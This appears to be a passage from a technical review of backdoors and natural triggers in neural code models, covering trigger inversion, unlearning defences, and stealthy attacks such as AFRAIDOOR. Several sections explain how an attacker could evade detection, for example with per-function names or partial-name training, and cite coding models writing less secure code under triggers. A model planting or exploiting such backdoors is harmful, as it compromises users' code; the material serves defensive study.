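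Zhang and colleagues measured this bias by dividing an instruction's frequency in the target class by its frequency in all other classes. If 20% of the functions in the target class contain the instruction and 1% of the others do, the ratio is 20. ASR tended to track this ratio more closely than it tracked class size. A trigger recovered from such a model results from how compilers generate code rather than from an attack. Chen and colleagues later reported natural triggers in models for source code too.

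### Later work on compiled programs

PELICAN dates from 2023, and many of its targets were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers that now dominate. The team also took a trigger derived from one model and tested it on DeepDi, a commercial tool that uses a different kind of network. DeepDi's F1 score for finding where functions begin and end fell from 91.64% to 16.67%. DeepDi's developers acknowledged the problem and said they were working on it. The developers of a second commercial tool, BinaryAI, said their new architecture was not affected.

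Three years later, similar models were still easy to fool. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim et al., 2026) tested six models that match similar functions, including SAFE and Trex, which PELICAN had also attacked. It applied eight kinds of change that preserve a program's behaviour, without using the models' gradients. In the most successful case, adding an average of 14.75 instructions made every pair of different functions look similar.

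The models had different weaknesses. Reordering blocks of code misled BinShot, which ignores the control flow between blocks, more than Gemini and Genius, which use it. Preserving behaviour was also still slow. One set of changes took more than two hours on 23 of the 620 original programs, so the team abandoned those attempts.

### From legal tokens to unchanged behaviour

The constraints on a trigger range from using real tokens to leaving the whole program's behaviour unchanged. This C function adds up the `n` numbers in an array:

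```c
int sum(int *a, int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];
    return s;
}
```

The table starts with the weakest rule and gives one change that breaks each.

| Rule | Change that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tokens from the vocabulary | `s` becomes a mixture of 55% `get` and 45% `tmp` | Nobody can type the name |
| Use legal identifiers | `int 2s = 0;` | The compiler rejects a name that starts with a digit |
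| Rename consistently and avoid clashes | Every `s` becomes `i` | The loop has its own `i`, so the function can only return 0 |
| Use correct types and compile | `testo_init s = 0;` | No type has this name |
| Keep the same behaviour | `int s = 1;` | The total is one too high |

The order is only approximate, since a program can satisfy a later rule while breaking an earlier one. For example, the function with every `s` changed to `i` compiles, so a compiler would not detect the clash.

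Images have none of these rules, so a pixel's brightness can change from 195 to 196 without harm. In machine code, the byte 195 (C3 in hexadecimal) is the instruction `ret`, which ends a function. Zhang and colleagues point out that 196 (C4) is not a valid instruction.

Text only has to satisfy the first rule. An attacker may prefer a natural phrase because it attracts less attention, but people can still read an ungrammatical sentence, and a text model still classifies it. Uhm and colleagues contrast this with a processor, where a single wrong bit can crash the program.

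For identifiers in source code, meeting the first three rules usually guarantees the other two, so a search for identifier triggers rarely has to consider what the code does. One exception is a program that looks up its own variables by name while running.

Machine code has to satisfy the strictest rules, and it has no freely chosen names to hide a trigger in. The closest equivalent to renaming is swapping registers, but an x64 processor has only 16 general-purpose registers, and some have fixed roles. Any other change affects what the processor does. Uhm and colleagues give the example of `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax`. Both set a register to zero, but the second also changes the processor's status flags, so swapping them can alter a later decision that depends on those flags.

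### A smaller search space with fewer paths through it

Requiring triggers to be valid instructions rules out most of the possible triggers. If a model for machine code had a vocabulary of only 200 tokens, there would be about 5 × 10²⁰ strings of nine tokens, compared with 119,640 instructions in PELICAN's dictionary. EliBadCode's filter for Java names reduces the possibilities much less, because most combinations of the tokens it keeps are legal.

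But requiring valid instructions can also stop a search from reaching a good trigger. Suppose a search that swaps or adds one token at a time has reached `push rbp`, and the best trigger is `mov rbp, rsp`. Changing the first token gives `mov rbp`, which is invalid because it lacks a source operand. A search that allows only valid code can't take this step, even if the gradient points towards it, while one that allows invalid code may end up with invalid code such as three `mov`s in a row.

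PELICAN avoids this problem by treating each whole instruction as a single choice, so the search can move from `push rbp` to `mov rbp, rsp` in one step. The search works best when its unit is the smallest piece that can change without making the code invalid. For identifiers, that unit can be a token, because replacing one legal piece of a name with another nearly always gives a legal name. Larger units are harder to list in advance, which is a problem for triggers that consist of rewritten statements, as in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025).

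Even with the dictionary, the space of real programs is not smooth, so gradient descent still passes through mixtures that no processor can run. The gradients only guide the search for valid instructions.

PELICAN succeeded, while DBS did poorly when Sun and colleagues restricted it to legal identifier tokens. PELICAN had an easier goal, however. It could use any instruction that caused enough errors, whereas DBS had to find something close enough to one planted name for unlearning to work. PELICAN therefore shows that mixtures can find some valid trigger, but not that they can recover a particular one.

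### Does a defender need code that compiles?

An attacker needs a trigger that works in a real program, but a defender who only wants to repair the model can use a token sequence that a compiler would reject, as long as the model reacts to it during fine-tuning. EliBadCode never compiles its candidates, and it still removed most of the effect of `testo_init`.

Validity may matter nevertheless, since unlearning failed when Sun and colleagues left out the vocabulary filter.

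Research on adversarial perturbations offers a more direct comparison. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on invalid or unrealistic examples and then attacked them with realistic ones. The table shows accuracy under realistic attack for three of their data sets.

| Task | Normal training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
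|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Detecting offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Detecting Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, although all of them broke basic rules, such as those linking the number of packets to the number of bytes. They helped a little for tweets and hardly at all for malware. Using four times as many did not improve the result for malware.

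Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the directions in which the two kinds of example moved the model's input or its internal representation. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.88 for this botnet data set and 0.92 for tweets, but only 0.39 for malware. The malware attack also made much larger changes than the unrealistic examples did.

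In the malware experiment, the team also trained the detector on examples that obeyed all their written rules for the input features but might not correspond to working programs. Accuracy was 75.75%, slightly lower than with no extra training, so obeying this partial set of rules was not enough to improve it. These experiments concern adversarial perturbations rather than planted backdoors, and the malware detector was a random forest, not a neural network. But they support the view that a defender's trigger has to affect the model in the same way as the attacker's, and that validity matters only as far as it helps with this.

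A defender could run into the same problem with `MOV MOV MOV`. That token sequence never occurs in working code, so StateFormer could learn to ignore it and still react to a valid instruction that reads memory through `rdx`. The defender could check for this by inserting such instructions into clean functions after unlearning and seeing whether StateFormer still predicts the extra parameter.

A defender can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two searches on language models that classify text. One adds vectors that need not correspond to any token, while the other tries only real tokens. On a task with seven classes, the vector search detected 35 of 40 backdoored models and the token search detected 38. Of ten clean models, the vector search wrongly flagged two and the token search one. In a timing test on a smaller model, the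 vector search took 20 minutes and the token search more than 23 hours.

Only the search over real tokens could return the trigger as text. For the planted phrase "Tell me seriously", it recovered 25 of 30 tokens across ten models in one version of the attack and all 30 in another. GBDA, the text method that had returned `MOV MOV MOV`, recovered no tokens in either version, and DBS recovered at most one.

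A defender needs a trigger in this readable form to search a code base for the attacker's samples. Proving that a weakness is exploitable also requires a program that compiles and behaves as before. The defender can check identifier triggers after the search by renaming a variable in a few real functions, compiling them, running their tests and measuring the model's response again. For machine code, restricting the search to whole instructions from the start is safer, because the text method lost much of its effect when Zhang and colleagues forced its triggers to be valid.

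## Triggers found in models that nobody poisoned

Zhang and colleagues used PELICAN to find natural triggers in models that analyse compiled programs. Chen and colleagues looked for them in models of source code, using the search that EliBadCode runs on backdoored models. They took models trained normally on public data, chose an output, and searched for a five-token name that produces it. They left out trigger anchoring, so their triggers may contain tokens that have no effect.

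The broader idea goes back to Tao and colleagues, who found 315 natural triggers in 56 clean models, most of them image classifiers. They define a backdoor regardless of how it arose. A model has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed change makes it misclassify most samples of a class, and a person would still classify the changed samples as before. Renaming a variable easily meets the last condition because the code still does the same thing.

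### Results in 44 scenarios

Chen and colleagues tried twelve target outputs on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, covering defect detection, code search, code summarization and code repair. In summarization, the model describes a function in words, and the trigger should make it replace a key word with its opposite, such as "open" with "close". In repair, the model corrects a faulty Java function, and the trigger should make it write `false` instead of `true`, or `!=` instead of `==`. The other eight scenarios are the four summarization targets on two larger models, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

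| Task and target | Measure | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective → non-defective | ASR | 57.18% | 9.94% | 73.82% |
| Non-defective → defective | ASR | 18.12% | 2.84% | 62.30% |
| Summarization, four targets | ASR | 1.25–9.88% | 7.14–22.43% | 0.98–5.23% |
| Repair, four targets | ASR | 2.18–9.07% | 1.21–5.97% | 1.21–3.85% |
| Code search, two target words | ANR | 23.59–30.86% | 24.56–31.56% | 26.45–26.59% |

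The low rates for summarization and repair don't necessarily mean that those models rely less on names. A defect detector has only two possible outputs, so any prediction that changes becomes the target. But a summarizer's description can change in thousands of ways, and only changes that introduce the chosen word count as successes. A repair model that writes `!=` instead of `==` in 5% of cases would also do more direct harm than a summarizer that uses the wrong verb.

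Defect detectors are often wrong even on clean code, which may make them easier to flip, but low accuracy can't be the whole explanation. CodeT5 was the least accurate of the three models, at about 60%, and by far the hardest to flip.

On StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, the attack success rate was between 2.58% and 10.35%. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models don't remove the problem. However, their comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training, because they fine-tuned the small models for summarization and used the larger ones as downloaded.

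In code search, the triggers moved snippets to between 24% and 32% of the way down the list of results, probably from near the middle. A planted trigger moves snippets to about 10% of the way down, or about 25% after EliBadCode repairs the model. If the two papers measured ranks the same way, a repaired search model is about as easy to manipulate as one that nobody poisoned.

### Attacking a model through a copy

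Since an attacker can't run the search on an online service, Chen and colleagues tested whether triggers found on one model work on another. They searched two models and tried the resulting triggers on a third that they had fine-tuned on the same data. They also searched a model fine-tuned on Python and attacked the same architecture fine-tuned on Java. The triggers still worked in both cases, but were usually weaker. They weakened less when the models shared fine-tuning data than when they shared an architecture.

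The hardest test used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The team had GPT-3.5 summarize Java methods, trained a model with 350 million parameters on the summaries, searched that model for triggers, and tried them on GPT-3.5. One of the four triggers worked on GPT-3.5, changing "open" to "close" with an ASR of 12%. Two others failed on GPT-3.5, and the fourth had already failed on the small model.

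A better copy of GPT-3.5 might have yielded more. Chen and colleagues checked the copy's quality by scoring both models' summaries on the same test set, and the BLEU scores were similar (11.86 for the copy and 12.78 for GPT-3.5). But natural triggers exploit a model's mistakes, and two models with similar scores can still make different mistakes.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 also depend heavily on names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed identifiers without changing what the programs did. The models generally performed worse, and their answers often followed the meaning of a misleading name. Special prompts and fine-tuning did not eliminate the problem. In *NameTrap* (2026), six coding agents (tools that edit code on their own) wrote insecure code in 31.1% of cases when variable names were chosen to suggest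 a particular weakness, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. An attacker has to choose such names for each file, so they are not universal triggers.

### Why `filename` works

Chen and colleagues trace natural triggers to training data in which some tokens occur unusually often with one output. For each token $t$, they compute $x_t$, the share of its occurrences that come with the target. For the target word "file", these are occurrences in code whose description contains "file". They then compare that share with the shares of all other tokens:

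$$z=\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean share and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose that the mean is 4% and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points. If 43% of the occurrences of `filename` come with "file", its z-score is 39 / 6 = 6.5. Chen and colleagues call a token biased if its z-score is above 3.

Each trigger they examined in CodeBERT contained at least one biased token.

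| Target word | Inverted trigger | Biased tokens and z-scores |
|---|---|---|
| file (search) | `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` | `filename` 6.50 |
| data (search) | `process_Correct_Data_data_csv` | `data` 17.77 |
| close (summary) | `company_sell_close_Compare_Close` | `close` 3.42, `Close` 6.42 |
| open (summary) | `oho_tight_opened_Online_Open` | `Open` 3.89 |

The threshold of 3 is not very strict for a large vocabulary. Even if the shares followed a normal distribution, about 68 of CodeBERT's 50,265 entries would exceed it by chance. Rare tokens can also get extreme scores, because a token that occurs once has a share of 0% or 100%. But chance would not keep producing biased tokens that match the target word in meaning.

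To test whether the biased tokens matter, the team removed one token at a time from the triggers. Removing `filename` raised the ANR from 30.99% to 40.86%, while removing unbiased tokens generally changed little. If the snippets started at 50%, the full trigger moved them up 19 points in the ranking, and the trigger without `filename` moved them up about half as far. Biased tokens also had little effect without the right combination of other tokens. The five most biased tokens did only slightly better than five random ones.

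This experiment shows that the model depends on `filename`, but not that an imbalance in the data caused the dependence. Testing that would require retraining on data in which `filename` is no more common with "file" than with other words. Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They retrained CodeBERT for defect detection while varying seven settings, including the batch size and learning rate, and the old triggers kept an average ASR of around 40%. This suggests that the data and the pre-trained encoder are the most likely sources.

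"Bias" is also a harsh word for some of these associations. A variable called `filename` is good evidence that a function handles files, and a search model that ignored it would return worse results. Chen and colleagues accept that the boundary between useful features and natural triggers is unclear. For them, the problem is relying on a feature so heavily that one name outweighs everything else in the code.

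The z-score analysis covers only code search and summarization, although the strongest triggers were in defect detection. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2023) provides separate evidence for defect detection. In one example, CodeBERT gave a function with a memory leak a 95% probability of being vulnerable. Renaming `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0` lowered the probability to 23%.

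Rahman and colleagues then replaced the variable names throughout the Devign test set. Random names left CodeBERT's F1 score at 0.61. Names that were common in functions with the opposite label and absent from functions with the same label lowered it to as low as 0.52. UniXcoder's score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Defect detectors therefore learn which names go with which label, although this test changed many names at once and used different ones in each function.

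Dataset bias is a weaker explanation for `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, the trigger that made CodeBERT miss a defect. In the Devign data, `TYPE` occurs in 10.49% of samples and `word` in 1.14%, but `Token` occurs in only two samples, `Operation` in seven and `Choice` in none. Fine-tuning therefore can't have taught the model to associate `Choice` with a label. Either `TYPE` and `word` account for most of the trigger's effect, or the search also exploited something unrelated to the data's label statistics.

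### Planted and natural triggers inside the model

Natural triggers change a model's internal representation of code more gradually than planted ones do. Chen and colleagues measured how far each kind of trigger moved the representations of 1,000 functions in CodeBERT's 12 layers.

| Trigger | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, in a backdoored model | 0.34 | 1.08 | 6.66 | 7.82 |
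| Natural, in a clean model | 0.97 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

The natural trigger has a larger effect than the planted one in the first seven layers, perhaps because it is a longer name. Its effect grows about threefold from the first layer to the last, compared with 23-fold for the planted trigger. When the team plotted the representations in two dimensions, functions with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while those with the natural trigger stayed mixed with clean functions.

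A plausible reason is that poisoning trains the model to treat hundreds of different functions alike whenever they contain the same name. A natural trigger has to work through features the model already uses for ordinary code.

A defender could use this difference by checking whether an inverted trigger produces a sudden jump between layers. Nobody seems to have tested this check on code models. The measurements cover one architecture and one task, and they use the planted trigger rather than an inverted version such as `Testo`. An attacker could also add a training penalty that keeps the jump small.

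### ScanNBT: collecting several triggers

A clean model may have many natural triggers, but EliBadCode's search returns only one for each label. Chen and colleagues developed ScanNBT to collect more. It works in rounds:

1. Start with five random tokens from the trigger vocabulary.
2. Swap tokens as EliBadCode does, measure the ASR after each iteration, and remember the best trigger so far.
3. When the ASR has not improved for ten iterations in a row, stop and store the best trigger.
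4. Ban the tokens of the stored trigger and start again with five new random tokens.

If the first round finds a trigger that depends on `filename`, banning that token pushes the next round toward another weakness. Without the ban, the new search might well end at `filename` again. But similar tokens such as `Filename` are still allowed, so the second trigger may exploit the same weakness under another spelling.

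Chen and colleagues chose ten iterations after trying values from 5 to 25. Using five ended rounds too early, and using more than ten took longer without finding better triggers. With EliBadCode's settings, any particular swap has about an 86% chance of being tried within ten iterations, so a round sometimes ends before trying a swap that would improve the trigger.

The team compared the diversity of the methods' triggers using Distinct-1, the number of different tokens in a set of triggers divided by the total number of tokens. For EliBadCode, which runs a single search, they kept every intermediate trigger whose ASR was within ten percentage points of the best. Distinct-1 was 0.21 for EliBadCode and 0.93 for ScanNBT on triggers meant to change CodeBERT's prediction from defective to non-defective.

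Most of that gap follows from how the methods work. EliBadCode changes one token per iteration, so 20 consecutive triggers contain at most 24 different tokens out of 100, a Distinct-1 of 0.24. ScanNBT forbids the tokens of earlier triggers. Its score is evidence that it returns different names, but not that each name exploits a different weakness. The team could have tested for different weaknesses by unlearning one trigger and checking whether the others still worked.

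The published algorithm also leaves the ban's scope unclear. Chen and colleagues write that the ban applies to the tokens being optimized, but their pseudocode applies it only to the random starting tokens. If the pseudocode is correct, later swaps could bring banned tokens back. This might explain why Distinct-1 was only 0.48 for one summarization target, although repeated tokens within a single trigger could also lower the score.

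ScanNBT's triggers were only slightly stronger than EliBadCode's in defect detection, with an average ASR of 22.03% compared with 20.86%. ScanNBT's ASR was higher in the direction from defective to non-defective (35.88% compared with 32.46%) but lower in the other (8.18% compared with 9.26%). With one result per setting, the difference could easily be chance. Both methods took about 15 minutes per direction.

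The same experiment suggests that a single search doesn't reliably measure a model's weakness. EliBadCode's triggers averaged an attack success rate (ASR) of 32.46% here and were all within ten points of the best, so the best can't have exceeded about 42%. In the main experiment, the same method reached 57% on the same kind of model. Unless the team measured ASR differently in the two experiments, trigger strength varies considerably between runs.

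### What a recovered trigger proves

Chen and colleagues recovered a name that flips 74% of predictions in a UniXcoder model trained on ordinary data. A strong inverted trigger therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it.

This seems to conflict with the false positive rate of zero that Sun and colleagues report for EliBadCode, especially since their clean models probably included defect detectors of the same three architectures. But EliBadCode compares labels with each other rather than measuring how strong a trigger is. Both labels are easy to reach in the clean UniXcoder model, so a comparison could pass it as clean even though both triggers are strong. The CodeBERT result is harder to explain this way because one label is much easier to reach than the other.

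Six clean models are also too few to rule out frequent false alarms. Suppose one downloaded model in 100 is backdoored, and a scanner catches every backdoored model but wrongly flags one clean model in ten. Among 1,000 downloaded models, it would correctly flag 10 and wrongly flag 99, so only about 9% of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

Researchers found this problem earlier in image models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of the TrojAI competition had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. Its method finds the neurons that distinguish the original class from the target class, then the neurons through which the recovered trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. The method removed 78% to 100% of an existing scanner's false alarms, but the scanner then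 missed up to 30% more of the backdoored models.

In code search, such a test would probably classify `filename` as natural for the target word "file". It might also misclassify BadCode's planted `rb` as natural, since the attacker picks a token that already has a weak link to the target word, so planted and natural triggers differ here mostly in degree.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can distinguish planted triggers from naturally occurring features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding hats to pictures of cats and leaving the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to classify them as cats. From the data alone, a detector can't determine whether somebody added the hats or they were in the original pictures. Khaddaj and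 colleagues propose assuming that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Their method for finding it needs that training set, which the user of a downloaded model doesn't have.

A defender with other clean data for the same task could also train their own model and test the recovered name on it. Chen and colleagues' transfer results suggest that a natural trigger would keep some of its effect, whereas an arbitrary name such as `testo_init` should lose nearly all of it. The check would work less well for `rb`, and a natural trigger that transfers badly would be mistaken for a planted one.

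CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes how DeepSeek-R1, a large commercial model, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. According to The Hacker News (2025), the share of vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt placed an industrial control system in Tibet. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports the suggested explanation that this was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules, but the measurements alone can't show whether it was accidental or deliberate.

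### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation?

Some researchers would not call a weakness in a clean model a backdoor. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change, found by optimization, that fools a model on many inputs. A name returned by EliBadCode's search, which uses an algorithm designed for adversarial attacks, also fits that description.

Chen and colleagues argue that a natural trigger comes from features in the training data that the model has learned as a shortcut, whereas a universal perturbation need not correspond to anything meaningful. On this view, the search for a trigger only reveals an existing weakness, which ordinary programmers can set off by accident. The trigger `filename`, for example, occurs in 3.66% of the samples in the Python data set. Tao and colleagues add that universal perturbations, as first defined, have no chosen target label and must be too small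 to notice, while backdoor triggers can be large and visible.

The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* takes the opposite view. It calls a universal adversarial patch a "ghost" backdoor because it exists even in a clean model, and distinguishes it from a real backdoor in two ways. An attacker can choose any trigger when planting a backdoor, but can only use patches the model is already vulnerable to. Planted triggers also usually succeed far more often. By both criteria, the names Chen and colleagues found are adversarial perturbations, since the attacker can't choose them and the most effective one flips only 74% of predictions, compared with at least 98% for triggers from CodePoisoner and BadCode.

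*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes its backdoors from naturally occurring adversarial examples by who can exploit them. Anyone may be able to exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, but the paper's backdoors require a secret key. Identifier backdoors fall in between, because a trigger such as `testo_init` works for anyone who types it, but at first only the attacker knows the name.

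The label "natural trigger" fits some of these triggers better than others. It fits `filename` well, because `filename` has a clear source in the data and removing it weakens the attack. `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` is a name no programmer is likely to write, and one of its tokens never occurs in the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues themselves call it an adversarially crafted pattern. Transfer between models doesn't show that a trigger is natural, because adversarial perturbations can transfer too.

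The label matters little for repairing the model, but it does matter for accusing a supplier of sabotage or estimating how often the model will fail when nobody is attacking it.

### Unlearning covers only what the search found

Chen and colleagues tested five defences against the triggers they had found. Activation clustering and KillBadCode remove suspicious samples from the training data. DeCE changes the training loss to make the model less likely to overfit to a trigger. CodePurify cleans suspicious tokens out of each input, and EliBadCode uses trigger unlearning. The table shows the ASR for defect detection, averaged over both directions.

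| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Unlearning had an advantage in this comparison because the team tested the model on the same triggers they had trained it to ignore, while the other defences had no information about those triggers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the concern but think it only partly explains the result. They argue that because ScanNBT also finds effective triggers, the weaknesses are not specific to EliBadCode's search. That shows clean models have other triggers, but not that unlearning protects against them.

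Unlearning can't remove a trigger that the search missed, and an attacker who finds one could use it on the repaired model with almost its original success rate. This is a realistic concern because ScanNBT's results show that EliBadCode's search misses effective triggers. The problem could be measured by unlearning EliBadCode's triggers and then trying ScanNBT's on the repaired model, but the ScanNBT paper doesn't report such a test.

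The figures for activation clustering and DeCE need similar caution. Both defences produce a newly trained model, but the team attacked it with triggers optimized for the old one, and a new search might find stronger triggers. Tao and colleagues searched again after retraining an image classifier on natural triggers. The ASR of small patches had fallen from 95% to 27%, but triggers that blend in half of another image still worked every time.

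Removing natural triggers can also reduce accuracy more than removing planted ones. In code search, unlearning natural triggers lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the correct result) by 2.5 to 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. When Sun and colleagues unlearned planted triggers, it fell by about one point at most. Unlearning `testo_init` removes nothing useful from a model, but unlearning `filename` weakens an association that helps it find code about files. A defender could repeat the search and the unlearning until only weak triggers remain, but each repetition might remove more useful associations.

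## Triggers that are long or change with the input

EliBadCode looks for a trigger of five tokens and inserts the same five tokens into every clean function. An attacker can undermine this search by planting a longer name or by planting different names in each function.

### Names with seven or ten tokens

Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on longer names by planting the triggers `testo_initRet`, `testo_init_retVal` and `testo_init_retVal_getFrame`, which they count as 5, 7 and 10 tokens, and running its usual five-token search. The table shows how much of each attack remained after unlearning.

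| Tokens in the planted name | ASR, defect detection | ASR, clone detection | ANR, code search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24% | 6.34% | 25.52% |
| 7 | 2.07% | 7.57% | 24.35% |
| 10 | 4.84% | 9.16% | 22.47% |

The repair became less complete as the name got longer, but it still removed most of the effect.

Recovering part of a name can be enough because the model can learn the backdoor without using the whole name. Every poisoned function contains all ten of the name's tokens, so one or two of them predict the target label as well as the full name does. If the model relies mainly on `testo`, unlearning `testo` disables most of the backdoor.

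The remaining tokens may still have a small effect, which would explain why more of the backdoor remains with longer names. Suppose `testo` adds 5 to the log-odds of the target label and each of the other tokens adds 0.3. Once the model has unlearned `testo`, the other three tokens of the shortest name add 0.9, and the other eight tokens of the longest add 2.4. A function that starts with log-odds of −2 would then flip to the target label only with the longest name.

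This was an easy test for EliBadCode, because all three names begin with `testo_init`, and `Testo` alone had already been enough to repair a model with that trigger. A harder test would use a name whose parts have no effect separately, so GCG, which swaps one token at a time, would have nothing to guide its search. An attacker could create such a trigger by adding correctly labeled functions that contain only part of the name to the training data.

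In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested backdoors that activate only if every string in a fixed set appears in the input. The tests used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the training data included inputs with only some of the strings, paired with normal answers. Kaneko used PICCOLO to find candidate strings, recorded which inputs containing them activated the backdoor, and trained another model on these records to recognize the trigger.

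With one or two strings, this model needed no more examples than a model trained on perfectly labelled data. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. These experiments used text models and separate strings rather than parts of one identifier, but the results suggest that inversion can handle moderately complex triggers and fails once they become complex enough.

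A defender could also search for ten tokens instead of five and use trigger anchoring to discard the extra tokens. That doubles the number of possible swaps to 640, so the chance of trying a particular swap in one iteration falls from 18% to about 10%. The search would need roughly twice as many iterations, which would take about two hours at most on Sun and colleagues' server.

Sun and colleagues argue that attackers can't gain much from longer names because ten-token identifiers are very rare and developers would easily notice them. This is plausible for ten tokens but less so for seven, since by their count up to one identifier in ten has more than five. If 5% of identifiers are that long, about 40% of functions with ten identifiers contain at least one such name. Long names are also normal in some kinds of code, such as `test_parser_returns_none_when_input_is_empty` in a test suite.

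The claim that developers would notice also lacks direct evidence. Sun and colleagues cite the BadCode paper, whose participants looked for short name fragments and for inserted logging lines. Someone who downloads a finished model never sees the poisoned training functions, so they could notice the name only when the attacker uses it.

### AFRAIDOOR: different names for every function

AFRAIDOOR, introduced by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, avoids a conspicuous trigger name by choosing new variable names for each function. The attacker uses a separate model to find names that already push that model towards the target output. For example, an attacker who wants an output about data might rename `path` to `data` (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*). The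 victim's model then trains on the renamed functions with the target output as their label, which strengthens the weak association between the names and the target.

The trigger is therefore a rule for choosing names. If $t(x)$ stands for the names chosen for function $x$, the attacker trains the model to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^*}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus t(x)),\,y^*\big),$$

while the defender's inversion loss has a single $t$ for all functions.

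Letting the defender choose separate names for each function would not solve this, because names tailored to one function can often fool a clean model too. A low loss would then no longer be evidence of a backdoor. Inversion averages over many functions to rule out such names, but AFRAIDOOR's backdoor uses triggers that resemble them.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on models that summarize functions or predict their names, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The attack success rate was between 94% and 99%. Most failures involved short functions, which have fewer names to change. Inputs averaged 77 tokens when the attack succeeded and 50 when it failed.

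They also applied spectral signatures, a defence that flags training samples with unusual internal representations as likely poisoned. In the summarization data, only 1.4% of the samples it flagged were poisoned by AFRAIDOOR, compared with about 95% for an attack that inserts the same dead code into every poisoned sample. After they removed the flagged samples and retrained the models, AFRAIDOOR's average ASR was still 93% for summarization and 77% for name prediction.

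Three software engineers also missed most of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned samples. They found only 4.45% of them, but all the samples with fixed dead code. The individual results are consistent with each engineer reviewing 15 AFRAIDOOR samples, with two engineers finding one each and the third finding none. One engineer ended up marking messy code as poisoned.

### How much one string removes

Sun and colleagues adapted AFRAIDOOR to classification and code search. The table shows the ASR before and after EliBadCode.

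| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 96.05% → 9.71% | 95.31% → 10.55% | 96.43% → 10.58% |
| Clone detection | 94.76% → 15.11% | 93.12% → 16.20% | 95.28% → 14.08% |

After unlearning, AFRAIDOOR's average ASR on defect detection is 10.3%, compared with 0.9% for CodePoisoner and 2.6% for BadCode. On clone detection, it is 15.1%, compared with 4.7% and 6.1%. In code search, EliBadCode did about as well against AFRAIDOOR as against the fixed triggers.

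A single string can weaken a trigger that changes with the input if the different names work partly through the same feature of the model. Yang and colleagues expect some overlap, because AFRAIDOOR pushes every function towards the same output and so needs names related to that output. Chang and colleagues also describe its triggers as similar to one another, which they attribute to the way it chooses each name separately.

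Suppose the names chosen for a function add 5 to the log-odds of the target label through a shared feature, and another 0 to 3 through associations specific to those names. If an inverted string activates the shared feature, the defender can use it to unlearn that feature. A function with log-odds of −2 without the trigger names then flips to the target label only if the specific associations add more than 2. This would explain both the large reduction and the larger remainder, but Sun and colleagues don't report which strings the search found for AFRAIDOOR, so the explanation is untested.

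Sun and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning on clean code alone for CodePoisoner and BadCode, but not for AFRAIDOOR. This fine-tuning may work better against AFRAIDOOR, because clean functions can contain the names AFRAIDOOR uses together with correct labels, but they never contain `testo_init`. Some of the reduction for AFRAIDOOR might therefore have happened without the inverted trigger.

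The other missing figure is how often AFRAIDOOR's names change a clean model's predictions. The attacker chooses these names as adversarial perturbations, so they probably flip some predictions even without a backdoor. If they flipped 8% of a clean detector's predictions, an ASR of 10% after unlearning would mean the backdoor is nearly gone.

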